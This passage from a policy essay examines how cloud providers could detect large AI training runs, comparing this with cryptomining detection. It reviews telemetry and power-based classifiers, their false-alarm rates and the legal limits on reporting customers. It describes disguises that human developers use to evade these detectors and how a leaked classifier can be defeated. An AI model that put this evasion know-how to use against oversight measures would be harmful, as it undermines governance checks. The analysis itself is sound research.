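| 50% | 50% | 120 days | $700 million |

A miner on stolen machines who slows down to avoid detection loses income but spends nothing extra, whereas a developer pays for every additional day. That should make the developer easier to deter, but the developer still ends up with a complete model, while a miner who runs at half speed for the same period gets only half the coins. A week's delay may matter little to a developer. Two months could hurt a company whose competitors release better models in the meantime, but a government that wanted a secret model might accept the delay. The deterrent therefore depends on how much a convincing disguise slows training, which Rahman and Tajdari tried to measure.

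An AI developer's biggest disadvantage relative to a miner is the need for tightly connected machines. TeamTNT allegedly took over more than 10,000 devices in one mining campaign, and their locations didn't matter. Splitting a training run among distant data centers slows the exchange of results between chips, and splitting it among accounts in one data center leaves heavy traffic between supposedly unrelated accounts. Spreading out is therefore one of the easiest tactics for a miner and probably one of the hardest for a developer, though the difference will shrink if training methods that need less communication work well at the largest scale.

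An AI developer also has fewer places to run its work than a miner, who can use free trials, container services and almost any neglected server. The developer's best alternative is to rent from a provider that monitors customers less, or to buy the chips.

Defenders get much more practice detecting miners than detecting disguised AI training. Attackers try to mine so often that Sysdig can collect their programs with decoy machines, and each failed attempt can provide a new signature or address. There is no similar collection of disguised frontier training runs, so researchers have to invent the disguises themselves, and a detector tested on those may miss one that nobody thought of. A single missed run could also make a rule about frontier models fail, whereas a provider that misses one miner in ten loses some money.

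The small number of attempts is a problem for the developer as well. Parks could lose an account and start mining on another the next day, and owners of Nvidia's cards could try as many times as they liked. A developer could test a disguise on a small cluster, but wouldn't know how the provider's detector or staff would react to 48,000 chips. If the provider stopped the run halfway, the developer might have spent $175 million and would have trouble returning under another name, since so few customers rent on that scale.

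Of the methods miners have used to escape detection, false explanations would probably work best for AI training. A developer could describe a training run as a scientific simulation or as work on a smaller model, and either would be more believable than the claim about 10,000 students, who never connected. If the provider couldn't tell from telemetry whether the description was true, it would have to press one of its largest customers for a better answer, without an unpaid bill to justify a suspension.

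## How well similar methods identify AI training

A provider that doubts a customer's description of a job has to rely on its own measurements. Almost all of the direct evidence on how well such measurements identify AI training dates from 2026. In the main experiments, detectors correctly classify 97% to 98% of short recordings of undisguised jobs. Detection rates for disguised training range from nearly 100% to less than 50%, depending mostly on whether the detector was trained on similar disguises. The 2026 experiments used either a simulation or at most eight GPUs, so they don't show whether these rates hold for a run on tens of thousands of chips.

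### What the 95% figure measured

For several years, policy papers relied on an accuracy figure of about 95%, which goes back to data from the MIT Supercloud, a university computing cluster. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) published 3,430 labeled jobs from the cluster and challenged other researchers to identify each job from one minute of readings from each GPU, including power draw, temperature and memory use.

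All of those jobs were AI training. The labels distinguish 26 types of neural network, mostly variants of well-known image models. The data included no inference, mining or scientific computing, so a classifier had to tell one kind of training from another. The best method that Tang and colleagues tried was right 93% of the time, and Heim and colleagues cite later work on the same data that reached 95%. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* repeats the 95% but misreads it as accuracy "in identifying AI training." The data can't show how often a detector would mistake something else for training.

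Random guessing among 26 types would be right about 4% of the time, so ordinary telemetry evidently still contains a lot of information about a job, and may contain more than customers would like. Heim and colleagues listed a model's architecture among the details that a provider could almost never verify without knowing something about the customer's code or data. Tang and colleagues' classifier, however, identified architectures from routine readings, at least the ones it had trained on.

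The 93% accuracy may be a little high because many jobs used several GPUs, and Tang and colleagues don't mention keeping each job's recordings together when they split the data into training and test sets. On the first minute of each job, the best accuracy was only 83%, probably because most jobs load their data similarly. A provider looking for a 60-day run can easily wait and use a later minute.

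Heim and colleagues doubted that a real cloud could match these figures, and warned that a 5% error rate might still be too high. They pointed out that the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, while real customers' software and data vary much more. The research also covered only a few hardware configurations. Later experiments have covered more hardware, but researchers still run the jobs.

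### Nine readings a second

Rahman and Tajdari tried to determine whether a GPU is training a model at all, which is closer to what a regulator wants to know. They recorded nine readings once a second: GPU activity, memory activity, the amount of memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data moving in each direction between the GPU and the rest of the computer. They did this on nine types of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-center chip. The 1,404 runs totaled about 117 GPU-hours.

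| Type of run | Number |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 |
| Disguised training | 421 |
| Inference | 352 |
| Scientific computing | 65 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 36 |
| Rendering and video | 36 |
| Idle GPU | 34 |
| Other | 14 |

The classifier summarizes each 30-second window with 166 statistics. In the version that Rahman and Tajdari designed for deployment, one random forest detects whether the window shows AI work. If it does, a second forest classifies the work as training or inference. The second forest uses only how power and memory use vary over time, not their absolute levels, because it might otherwise just learn which chips or models draw the most power.

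The classifier correctly labeled 98.2% of windows from runs it had not trained on, with a recall of 98.9% and a false-positive rate of 3.06%. Rahman and Tajdari kept all the windows from a run together when they divided the data, which avoids an overlap between training and test data that may have inflated the results of some mining detectors. The non-training workloads included mining, but the published rates combine all of these workloads, so they don't show how often the classifier labels mining as training.

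Many of the 1,404 runs repeated the same programs. Rahman and Tajdari also trained the classifier with one ordinary workload left out at a time and tested it on the missing one, which better indicates how it would perform in a cloud full of unfamiliar software. Accuracy averaged 97.6%. The performance of the mining detectors built by Tanana and by Shi and colleagues dropped much more on new material.

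When trained on eight GPU models and tested on the ninth, the classifier was still right at least 99.4% of the time. A classifier trained on a single consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-center chips, but a provider has no reason to train one this way, since it can collect examples on its own machines.

Training performs many calculations for each byte it fetches from memory, but a simpler detector that used only this ratio, and not the pattern over time, would probably do much worse. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations of work other than training on one GPU model, and 101 of them (35%) had ratios in the range typical of training.

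Rahman and Tajdari also argue that no disguise can remove the extra energy use of training. After a model processes a batch of text, training requires calculating how to change each parameter, which takes about twice as much computation as processing the text. Training on a given amount of text therefore takes about three times as much energy as running the model on it. This is true, but a provider doesn't know how much text a customer is processing, and a busy inference cluster can use as much power as a training cluster. The extra energy use limits how much training a developer can hide with a given amount of power, but it isn't enough by itself for a provider to identify which cluster is training.

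A study of Microsoft's Azure cloud, which Rahman and Tajdari cite, offers better support. It found that training and inference have systematically different power patterns. The study was designed for energy planning, but its data came from a large commercial cloud.

No run in the experiment used more than eight GPUs, all in one server, whereas a frontier run also sends data between thousands of servers. Rahman and Tajdari expect this extra communication to make training more distinctive, which seems likely, but they couldn't test it. They acknowledge that they didn't test inference for many users at once, which many of a cloud's largest GPU customers are probably running. None of the training they describe is reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its time generating answers and the rest learning from them. Even a reinforcement learning run that nobody is trying to disguise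 might therefore look like a mixture of inference and training.

### Disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari focused mostly on disguised training. Over five rounds, they alternated between inventing ways to hide training and retraining the classifier to detect them, and ended up with 20 families of disguise. The table gives the share of disguised training that the classifier detected.

| Round | After training on undisguised jobs only | After training on other disguises, but not this one |
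|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | Not tested | 43–87% |

Once the classifier had trained on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. The right-hand column is more relevant, because a developer with a lot at stake would try a new disguise. The average there is 92% across all 20 families, with five below 90%. A provider that had trained its detector only on ordinary jobs, as most mining research did, could miss some disguises completely.

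In the fifth round, the evaders could examine the fourth round's classifier, and they reduced its detection rate to as little as 6%. The 43% rate is for a later version trained on other disguises from the fifth round. So if a provider's detector leaked, its detection rate could fall well below 43% until the provider retrained it. Rahman and Tajdari released their classifier and invited others to defeat it, which is good for research, but a provider would be unwise to use the released version.

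The multi-GPU results are the best and the most relevant to frontier training. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of all four multi-GPU families without having seen them before. The data that these GPUs exchange gives the classifier more information. But four families is a small sample, and a developer about to spend $350 million on a training run could afford to test far more disguises than Rahman and Tajdari did in 117 GPU-hours.

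Some disguises that escaped detection in GPU readings showed up in the power drawn by the rest of the computer. Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's power reading on one desktop computer with the total measured by a smart plug at the wall. The rest of the computer drew 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific jobs, but 180 to 230 watts under several disguises that kept the main processor busy. A provider that measures power for the whole server would also have this clue.

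### Readings from outside the chip

All of these rates hold only if nobody has falsified the telemetry, which is doubtful where the customer's own system supplies it. For a company that owns its chips, Rahman and Tajdari would require special hardware to protect the readings, sign them, and confirm that the monitoring software is genuine. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores what an outsider could still learn if neither the computer nor the GPU were trustworthy. The method uses the timing of calculations and the behavior of memory as statistical signs that a GPU is busy.

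Another method is to measure the electricity going into the chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and took 10 million samples a second. They recorded 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads for five seconds at a time. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power at the end of each step, when the chip updates the model's parameters and is mostly waiting for its memory.

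Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four ways of disguising AI training. For each disguise, they gave the classifier examples of the other three to learn from. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and 48% to 88% under the fourth, which is similar to the disguise that most often defeated Rahman and Tajdari's classifier. Adding a rule that checks for the drop in power raised detection under the fourth disguise to at least 98%. Gargiulo and Kulp set the rule so that it wouldn't flag any non-training recording in their collection, so it might cause more false alarms on other programs.

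Gargiulo and Kulp also found that the four disguises slowed training by between 28% and 69%, which could deter developers by making training more expensive. A developer who paid by the hour for Heim and Egan's training run would pay between about $490 million and $1.1 billion instead of $350 million. Cheaper disguises may exist, since the study tested only four.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* describes a similar probe on another H200. Its author, Tom Kimpson, trained the detector of undeclared work on recordings of a small language model answering requests and of an idle GPU. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. Kimpson then ran it on a day's recordings in which short training episodes interrupted the declared work. It detected all 188 episodes, typically within three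 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

One false alarm every 8.8 hours is excellent for a single chip, but 48,000 chips would produce about 5,500 false alarms an hour. A provider could remove most of these by acting only when many chips trigger alarms together, because a large training run affects all of its chips at once and random errors don't. But if a customer updated its inference software, every chip might depart from the recorded pattern at the same time, and the provider would have to investigate or record a new pattern.

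The detector also depends on a good record of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the record, the detector was in alarm for almost all of the GPU's idle time. A provider would notice this, but with another faulty record, the detector missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so it appeared to be working perfectly. Kimpson suggests testing the detector with a known training job. A provider could easily do this on its own machines, although the test wouldn't expose every kind of faulty record.

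### Power readings from a whole building

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether an inspector could detect training from an entire facility's power supply. The suspect is the company that operates the data center, with no cloud provider as an intermediary. The inspector can't trust the operator's telemetry, but can attach a sealed meter to the incoming cable.

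The amount of power a data center uses isn't enough to identify AI training. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a 10-megawatt load could belong to any of hundreds of data centers, many of which don't do AI work. Kimpson and colleagues instead look for a rhythm, because the power use of a large training run rises and falls about once a second. The rhythm drifts as chips heat up or connections slow down, so their detector tracks it over time, using a method borrowed from sonar and the search for gravitational waves.

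Kimpson and colleagues tested the detector on simulated five-minute recordings. They set it to raise a false alarm on 1% of recordings in which inference was the main job. At that setting, it detected 96% to 100% of undisguised training runs, depending on how much the rhythm drifted. A simpler test for a fixed rhythm detected 98% with no drift but only 23% with moderate drift. The detector requires a power meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32%, so a provider's existing power meters might be too slow.

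A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so a 1% false-alarm rate per recording would still mean about three false alarms a day at every facility. Kimpson and colleagues therefore added a test that accumulates evidence from one recording to the next. The test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

They also tried eight disguises. Only one could hide more than about a quarter of the recordings, and its strongest version hid 73%. Over a full day, the cumulative test still caught 87% of the runs that used this version. For most of the remaining runs, the evidence never built up, so the inspector could have watched for a year without detecting them. The hourly vote in mining detection has the same limitation. But in a small experiment on a real GPU, training with the disguise needed 93% more computation to reach the same result.

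The simulation is the main reason for caution. Kimpson and colleagues took its training patterns from published measurements, but they had to design the inference patterns themselves and didn't check them against real data. They also assumed that one job used 90% of the facility's AI power. A cloud data center may have many customers, so a provider would need to meter each large cluster separately. The method detects a rhythm in power use, and some inference could have a similar rhythm, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight. Equipment that smooths a data center's power use could remove the rhythm, and an operator might install it to help the electricity grid.

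*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* described classifying chips by power use and similar signals as "likely difficult" in 2024 if a government was trying to cheat. I think the newer results make it look somewhat less difficult, but a government could pay for the extra computation that the best disguises require.

### From error rates to false alarms

The base-rate problem affects training detectors too. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 GPU workloads, 10 of which are large training runs that it must report. These counts are invented, but the error rates are Rahman and Tajdari's. Their classifier would detect 98.9% of the reportable runs, but it would also flag 3.06% of the other 9,990 workloads, or about 306. Only about 3% of its alarms would be correct, and staff would have to investigate roughly 31 other workloads for every reportable run they found.

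Now suppose that only 50 customers, including the 10 with target runs, rent clusters large enough for such a run, and the provider ignores everyone else. The classifier wrongly flags about one of the other 40, and its precision rises to 89%.

| Target runs | Workloads checked | False-positive rate | Expected false alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 3.06% | 306 | 3% |
| 10 | 50 | 3.06% | 1.2 | 89% |
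| 10 | 50 | 10% | 4 | 71% |
| 1 | 50 | 3.06% | 1.5 | 40% |
| 1 | 50 | 10% | 4.9 | 17% |

The table includes rows with a 10% false-positive rate because the 40 innocent customers would be harder to classify than the average workload in Rahman and Tajdari's tests. Those tests included idle GPUs and video rendering, while customers with tens of thousands of AI chips mostly do AI work. The last two rows matter because a provider might see only one reportable run in a year. It would still have only a handful of customers to call, but it should not send the alarms straight to a regulator.

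The example overstates the classifier's usefulness because it assumes that none of the other 9,990 workloads are training, when many cloud customers train small models. If a fifth of those workloads were small training runs, the classifier would correctly identify nearly 2,000 of them as training, but none would be reportable. Less than half a percent of its alarms would then be for reportable runs. Even a classifier that recognized training perfectly would have this problem, so the provider also needs information about scale.

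The rates also apply to 30-second windows, not whole jobs. If the errors were random, a provider that acted on any one of the 120 windows in an hour would soon flag almost everyone. An hourly vote like the one for mining would prevent this, but the 306 false alarms would remain if 3% of innocent programs consistently resemble training. The errors are probably partly random and partly consistent. A false-positive rate per job, measured on real customers' work, would be more useful to a provider than any of the published figures.

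### The shortcut of scale

For the largest training runs, the provider may be able to find nearly all of the candidates without a classifier. The number of chips that a run needs is:

chips = total operations / (top speed of one chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds)

Heim and Egan estimated 48,000 H100s by assuming that each chip would run for 60 days at 40% of its top speed of about 10^15 operations a second. A provider's sales and billing staff would notice an order that large. Heim and Egan also suggested automatic warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold.

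Newer chips reduce the number needed. Nvidia rates the B200 at a little over twice the speed of the H100 for the 16-bit numbers that Heim and Egan assumed. The B200's rated speed roughly doubles again for 8-bit numbers, which some developers now use for training. A developer can also use fewer chips by training for longer. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, assume that a developer would accept at most about 18 months, because by then its competitors would have moved ahead. The table keeps the threshold at 10^26 operations and assumes that every chip achieves 40% of its top speed.

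| Chip and number format | Chips for a 60-day run | Chips for an 18-month run |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 48,000 | 5,300 |
| B200, 16-bit | 21,000 | 2,300 |
| B200, 8-bit | 11,000 | 1,200 |

Even the smallest number of chips in the table is a large order, and 11,000 would attract attention from sales staff. But 1,200 chips stand out much less than 48,000, so a provider that looked only for enormous clusters could miss a slow run. It should instead add up each customer's usage over a year or more, because the total number of operations is the same however long the run takes.

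The shortcut works less well at lower thresholds. A training run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations needs about 4,800 H100s or 2,100 B200s for 60 days. At Heim and Egan's price of $5 per chip-hour, the H100s would cost about $35 million, which many more organizations can afford. The provider's shortlist would be longer and include more customers who are not doing such training.

Providers also can't tell from scale what a customer did with the chips. Heim and colleagues point out that the same cluster could run one large training run, several small ones, or inference. In 2023 it was reasonable to suspect that anyone who rented 48,000 H100s was training a frontier model. Serving AI to more than a billion people now takes very large clusters too, so such an order is weaker evidence of training than it was. The classifier is still necessary, but it only has to sort a short list of customers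 the provider already knows.

A developer could try to stay off every provider's shortlist by splitting a training run among several providers. Seferis and Fist think providers could detect this by sharing records, but their method requires each provider to recognize the type of job first.

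## Who wants the detection and who may lawfully require it

Cloud providers have commercial reasons to look for miners even without a legal requirement. Miners who never pay occupy machines that the provider could rent to someone else, and miners who hijack a customer's account leave the provider to argue with that customer about the bill. Google also uses mining detection, and the credits it gives customers for missed attacks, to sell a premium security service.

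Providers have much less reason to look for AI training than for cryptocurrency mining. Training is legal, and the run of 10^26 operations that Heim and Egan describe would earn the provider at least $350 million in rent. Even a more accurate detector would mostly find good customers, and a duty to report would force the provider to give their names to a government.

Some of those customers are also competitors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop their own AI models, so a company that trains a model on their machines may not want them to know much about it. AWS promises in its service terms not to use a customer's content, or data about the customer's usage, to compete with that customer. A classifier that recognized training runs would produce data of this kind. The promise doesn't stop AWS from running the classifier, but customers would have to trust AWS to keep the results from Amazon's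 AI teams.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a civil liberties group, warned the Commerce Department that heavy demands for personal data might also send foreign customers to providers outside the US. Egan and Heim correctly predicted in 2023 that rules with a large effect on privacy would cause an industry backlash. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, told the department it had "grave concerns" about the reporting proposal, partly because of customers' privacy.

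### What customers have agreed to

A provider that acts against a miner is usually enforcing its own contract. AWS forbids customers to use "the Services to mine cryptocurrency" or to let their own users do so. The clause appears in the terms of May 11, 2026, and ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to contracts, found it still there on October 2. Unlike Microsoft's rule, the clause makes no exception for customers with permission, so AWS's approval process for open mining presumably works through a separate agreement.

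Providers are stricter about free computing. AWS may charge its standard rates to anyone who mines on a free offer, and may suspend the account. Google had banned mining in its free trial by 2017, according to a Japanese blog post, *GCPのFree Trialでは暗号通貨の採掘が禁止されている* (2017). Its author guessed that Google singled out mining because too many people were doing it to ignore.

The general terms that apply to every AWS service do not restrict the training of AI models, but two of them could help AWS check on a training run. One requires customers to give accurate information when they ask for higher usage limits. The other requires them to supply material that AWS reasonably requests to verify their compliance with the contract. A developer who described a training run as a climate simulation to get more chips would therefore be in breach, even though the training itself was allowed.

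A provider could go further and require customers to declare any training run above a certain size. It would then use detection to enforce a promise the customer had made, as it does with mining. But a provider that added this clause on its own would risk losing large customers to one that didn't, so the clause is unlikely to spread unless a government requires it of all providers.

### The rule proposed in January 2024

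The US government tried to create such a duty with the rule that the trade groups opposed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required providers to report within 15 days of gaining "knowledge" that a foreign customer was training, or could train, a large AI model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. The bureau left the technical definition of these models to later rules, which might have included a threshold of computing power. It estimated that the proposal would affect at least 25 providers, and as many as 1,837 firms if every American telecommunications reseller also resold cloud computing.

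The bureau defined knowledge broadly, to include both certainty and awareness of a "high probability" that something was true or would happen. The government could infer that awareness if a provider consciously disregarded facts it had or willfully avoided finding out. The bureau took most of this definition from its export rules, which companies that sell controlled goods already follow.

None of the proposal's four examples involves a provider discovering training by monitoring its machines. In one, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a model that meets the definition. In another, an American company invests in a foreign company partly by giving it computing credits, and has reason to believe the foreign company will use them to train such a model. In the other two, an American company trains the model for a foreign customer. The bureau seems to have been thinking mainly of customers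 who are open about their plans.

The maximum civil penalty for breaking the rule was $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For a $350 million training run, the maximum would be $700 million. A person who broke the rule willfully could face a fine of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison. Providers with good programs against abuse could be exempt from the identity checks, but not from the duty to report.

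The proposal appears never to have taken effect. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, listed it as not enacted in March 2025, and no final version seems to have followed. The draft AI rule that the Commerce Department withdrew in March 2026 was a different one, about permits for exporting chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The proposal's identity checks came from an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2021, but its duty to report came from the 2023 order that Trump later revoked.

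Newer American rules also focus on chips. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* describes a January 2025 rule that added reporting duties and a customer-vetting form for chip manufacturing. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes a later policy statement about chips for AI training. An exporter may need a license if it has "knowledge" that the resulting model could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in countries under an arms embargo, including China. This is close to the standard in the 2024 proposal, but it applies to exporters and doesn't require providers to monitor the machines they rent out.

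The EU's AI Act and California's 2025 law place their main duties on the companies that develop AI models. A cloud provider that noticed a customer's large training run in late 2026 would therefore probably have no general duty to report it to the US government or the EU.

### When the detector is wrong

A false alarm about mining usually stays between the provider and the customer. If AWS reasonably believes that a customer's content breaks a material term of the contract, it normally gives the customer notice and two business days to remove the content before acting. It can act immediately if the content might disrupt its services. A mistaken suspension could harm a customer more than a mistaken report to a regulator, for example if it takes down a shop's website on its busiest day. But the customer at least knows what has happened and can explain what the machine was doing.

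Under the 2024 proposal, a false alarm about training would have given the government a detailed file on the customer:

- the names of the customer and its ultimate owners, with addresses, emails and telephone numbers
- credit card, account or cryptocurrency wallet numbers
- the internet addresses used to reach the account, with dates and times
- the estimated number of operations in the training run, its expected start and end dates, and the type of chip
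- the customer's methods of protecting the finished model, and any security incident in the past four years that exposed a model or its code

The proposed reporting section gave the customer no chance to respond before the provider filed a report. If the provider later learned that the report was wrong, it had to send a corrected one within 15 days. If a provider had mistaken a pharmaceutical company's molecular simulations for model training, the government would still know after the correction who owned the company, how it paid and how much computing it had bought.

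A detector could supply only part of this file. Telemetry and billing records can provide the number of operations and the dates, but not a customer's security incidents over four years. The provider would have to ask the customer about those, so it would often discover a false alarm before reporting it. The proposal also required the provider to certify that each report was "true, correct, and complete." A careful lawyer would not sign that certification based on a classifier that wrongly flags about 3% of innocent recordings.

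The penalties, however, favored reporting. A provider that failed to report faced up to twice the value of the transaction, while one that reported an innocent customer in good faith probably risked only that customer's business, so a nervous provider might have reported doubtful cases. With mining, the provider bears some of the harm from both kinds of mistake, because it loses money to the miners it misses and goodwill from the customers it wrongly suspends.

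### The Stored Communications Act

The most direct legal objection came from Salgado and Litt (2024), who argued in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem* that the Act forbids what the proposal would require. Salgado had been Google's director of law enforcement and information security, and Litt had been the top lawyer for the Director of National Intelligence.

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986 to protect the privacy of data held by communications and computing companies. It covers companies that offer the public "computer storage or processing services," which closely matches the proposal's definition of a cloud provider. These companies may not give the government customer records without a legal process such as a subpoena, court order or warrant, unless an exception applies. Reporting a customer's name within 15 days, with no subpoena, would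 seem to break this law.

The department based its proposal on a law from the 1970s that gives the president broad powers in a national emergency. Salgado and Litt replied that neither an executive order nor a regulation can override a statute, and that a specific, later law normally prevails over a general, earlier one. The Stored Communications Act has no exception for national emergencies, though Congress could have added one.

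CDT made the same argument and considered the exceptions. The emergency exception requires imminent danger of death or serious injury, which renting chips doesn't create. CDT also ruled out the exception for customers who consent.

The exceptions fit mining much better than AI training. A cryptojacker's victim will usually consent to disclosure. The Act also allows a provider to disclose records when necessary to protect its own rights or property, which should cover a customer who mines and doesn't pay. A provider can therefore generally take a mining case to the police, but it has no similar freedom to report a customer who is training a model lawfully and paying for it.

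Salgado and Litt pointed out that the proposal didn't mention the Act. An agency normally answers such objections when it issues a final rule, so the department may never have had to answer this one. There are several possible ways around the problem, each with a drawback.

The government could use a subpoena, which CDT accepts for a criminal investigation, or in some cases a national security letter, which demands records without a judge's approval. But the government has to know which customers to ask about, and the proposal was meant to tell it about customers it had not heard of.

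Providers could instead require all customers to consent to such reports before they rent large clusters. Courts disagree about how much a person gives up by accepting standard terms of service, but a contract for 48,000 chips negotiated by a company's lawyers should be better evidence of consent than a box ticked on a website.

The simplest solution may be BSA's proposal that customers report their own training. The Act limits what providers disclose about their customers, but it doesn't stop customers from disclosing their own activity. Self-reporting would be least useful for detecting customers who are determined to hide their training.

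Congress could also change the law, although the pressure seems to be toward more privacy. *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) proposes requiring the government to get a warrant whenever it demands the content that users store. That would make content inspection harder to require, whereas the dispute over the 2024 proposal was mostly about customer records.

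### Measurements and judgments

The US Constitution limits what the government can learn through a provider and what it can make a provider say. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a student article in a Harvard law journal, examines these limits and distinguishes objective measurements of computing from subjective assessments of what a model could do.

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't restrict a private company that searches for its own reasons, but a company that searches mainly to help the government may count as the government's agent. Most of the relevant cases involve images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online companies to report such images when they find them, but not to look for them. In *United States v. Miller*, an appeals court held that Google wasn't a government agent when it compared users' files with known images,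 because no law required the comparison. In another case, Facebook needed only to state an independent business purpose for its monitoring.

By this reasoning, mining detection is legally safe because providers want to find miners anyway. Lu thinks the 2024 proposal would also have been safe, since it required providers to report what they knew but did not require them to monitor anyone. A law that ordered them to search for training runs would be more vulnerable to legal challenge. A provider could cite its ban on malicious uses as its own reason to search, but Lu thinks a court would find it hard to believe that detailed monitoring introduced after a new law had a purely private purpose.

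Even a government agent may collect information that the Fourth Amendment doesn't protect. Courts have held that people lose much of their constitutional protection for records they hand to a company in the ordinary course of business, such as the telephone numbers they dial. Lu expects courts to treat usage logs and records of computing purchased the same way, but not encrypted content. Content-blind detection therefore has a legal advantage as well as a commercial one.

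The boundary may be less clear for detailed telemetry. In 2001 the Supreme Court held in *Kyllo v. United States* that police had searched a house when they measured its heat from the street. Inferring what a chip is doing from its power draw is a little similar, and Tang and colleagues showed that routine readings can be used to identify what type of model a customer is training. But *Kyllo* depended mostly on the special protection the law gives the home. And the 2024 proposal covered only foreign customers, and foreigners abroad have much weaker Fourth Amendment rights than Americans.

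Federal appeals courts are split on whether the government needs a warrant to open a file that software has flagged but no employee has opened. Two have required a warrant, and two have not. A provider whose staff examined each suspected training run before reporting it would be less exposed to this dispute, which is another argument for using the classifier only as a first filter.

The First Amendment protects companies from some compelled speech, but courts are fairly tolerant of laws that make businesses disclose information if it is purely factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome to provide. Lu thinks a requirement to report a customer's name, the amount of computing used and the time of a training run would pass this test. A requirement to report whether a model might help with cyberattacks probably would not, because the provider would have to judge the model's purpose and abilities,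 often without access to it.

A requirement to break the provider's own encryption would face the most resistance. Lu compares it to the FBI's 2016 attempt to make Apple write software to unlock an iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way, so the court never settled whether forcing Apple to write the software would be compelled speech. Some scholars think such software is purely functional and the First Amendment doesn't cover it. Lu replies that a provider's encryption also expresses its public commitment to privacy, and that a law requiring access to every customer's data would be far broader than an order about one phone.

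The table applies Lu's analysis to what a provider might have to report. Lu doesn't discuss classifier output, so that row extends the argument.

| Information in the report | Fourth Amendment problem for the customer? | First Amendment problem for the provider? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Chip-hours, start and end dates | Unlikely | Unlikely |
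| A classifier's finding that a job is probably training | Unclear; depends on how revealing the telemetry is | Unclear; the reading is a fact, but the conclusion may be wrong |
| Whether the model could help with cyberattacks | Likely if the provider must examine the model | Likely |
| Contents of encrypted memory | Likely | Likely if the provider must build a way in |

Workload classification falls between Lu's two categories. "This customer trained a model" is a statement of fact, but the provider may have only a probability to support it, whereas it can measure that a customer used 10^26 operations in 60 days. A law could reduce the problem by requiring providers to report the measurements and leaving the government to draw the conclusion. The government would then receive records about many customers who weren't training anything, including telemetry that they might most want to keep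 private. Lu acknowledges more generally that the information easiest to collect lawfully is often not the best guide to danger.

### A reason not to look

A duty that begins with knowledge can discourage providers from acquiring that knowledge. Suppose two providers serve the same foreign customer, but only one has built a training classifier. The classifier flags the customer's cluster every hour for a month. That provider now has evidence of a high probability of training, and under the 2024 proposal it would risk a large penalty if it did nothing. The other provider has no such evidence. BSA's claim that providers can't tell what customers use their computing for would also have become a useful legal defense, giving providers a reason not to develop ways to tell.

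The Bureau of Industry and Security anticipated part of this problem when it included the willful avoidance of facts. *US Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements in Key Technology* (2024), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, calls this a rule against willful blindness. The rule would probably cover a provider that rented 48,000 chips to a foreign AI company and told its sales staff not to ask what the chips were for. It is less likely to cover a provider that never built an experimental classifier, because that provider hasn't avoided a particular fact about a particular customer. In its explanation of the penalties, the bureau also wrote that a provider would be in violation if it "knows or should know" of a transaction and doesn't report it. "Should know" could reach further, but only if the government could show what a reasonable provider would have noticed.

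The proposal never took effect, so nobody has observed how cloud providers would respond to it. The best comparison is again the reporting of child abuse images. That duty also applies only to what a company knows, yet Google, Facebook and Microsoft all chose to search. A knowledge standard therefore doesn't always lead companies to avoid finding out. But these companies had strong reasons of their own to search. Microsoft told a court that such images could seriously harm its reputation. A customer who trains a large model poses little danger to a provider's reputation, which might suffer more if customers learned that the provider was monitoring them for training.

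The three largest cloud providers all sell confidential computing, which uses machines whose memory the provider can't read, so they have already chosen to know less about some customers. They did this because customers wanted privacy, not to escape a duty to report. But a knowledge standard, under which providers must report only what they know, would give them another reason to sell confidential computing.

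The incentive matters more for customers who lie about a run's purpose, split it between accounts, or rent a smaller cluster for a long time than for the most obvious training runs, which sales staff would notice anyway. A classifier would also be most useful for detecting those customers.

The bureau asked which "red flags" should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a model covered by the rule, and the answers could have narrowed this gap. If a large order and a certain number of chip-hours had been enough, a provider couldn't have protected itself by not building a classifier, because it needs those records for billing. The presumption would also have applied to some customers who were only running finished models, giving the provider a good reason to identify them.
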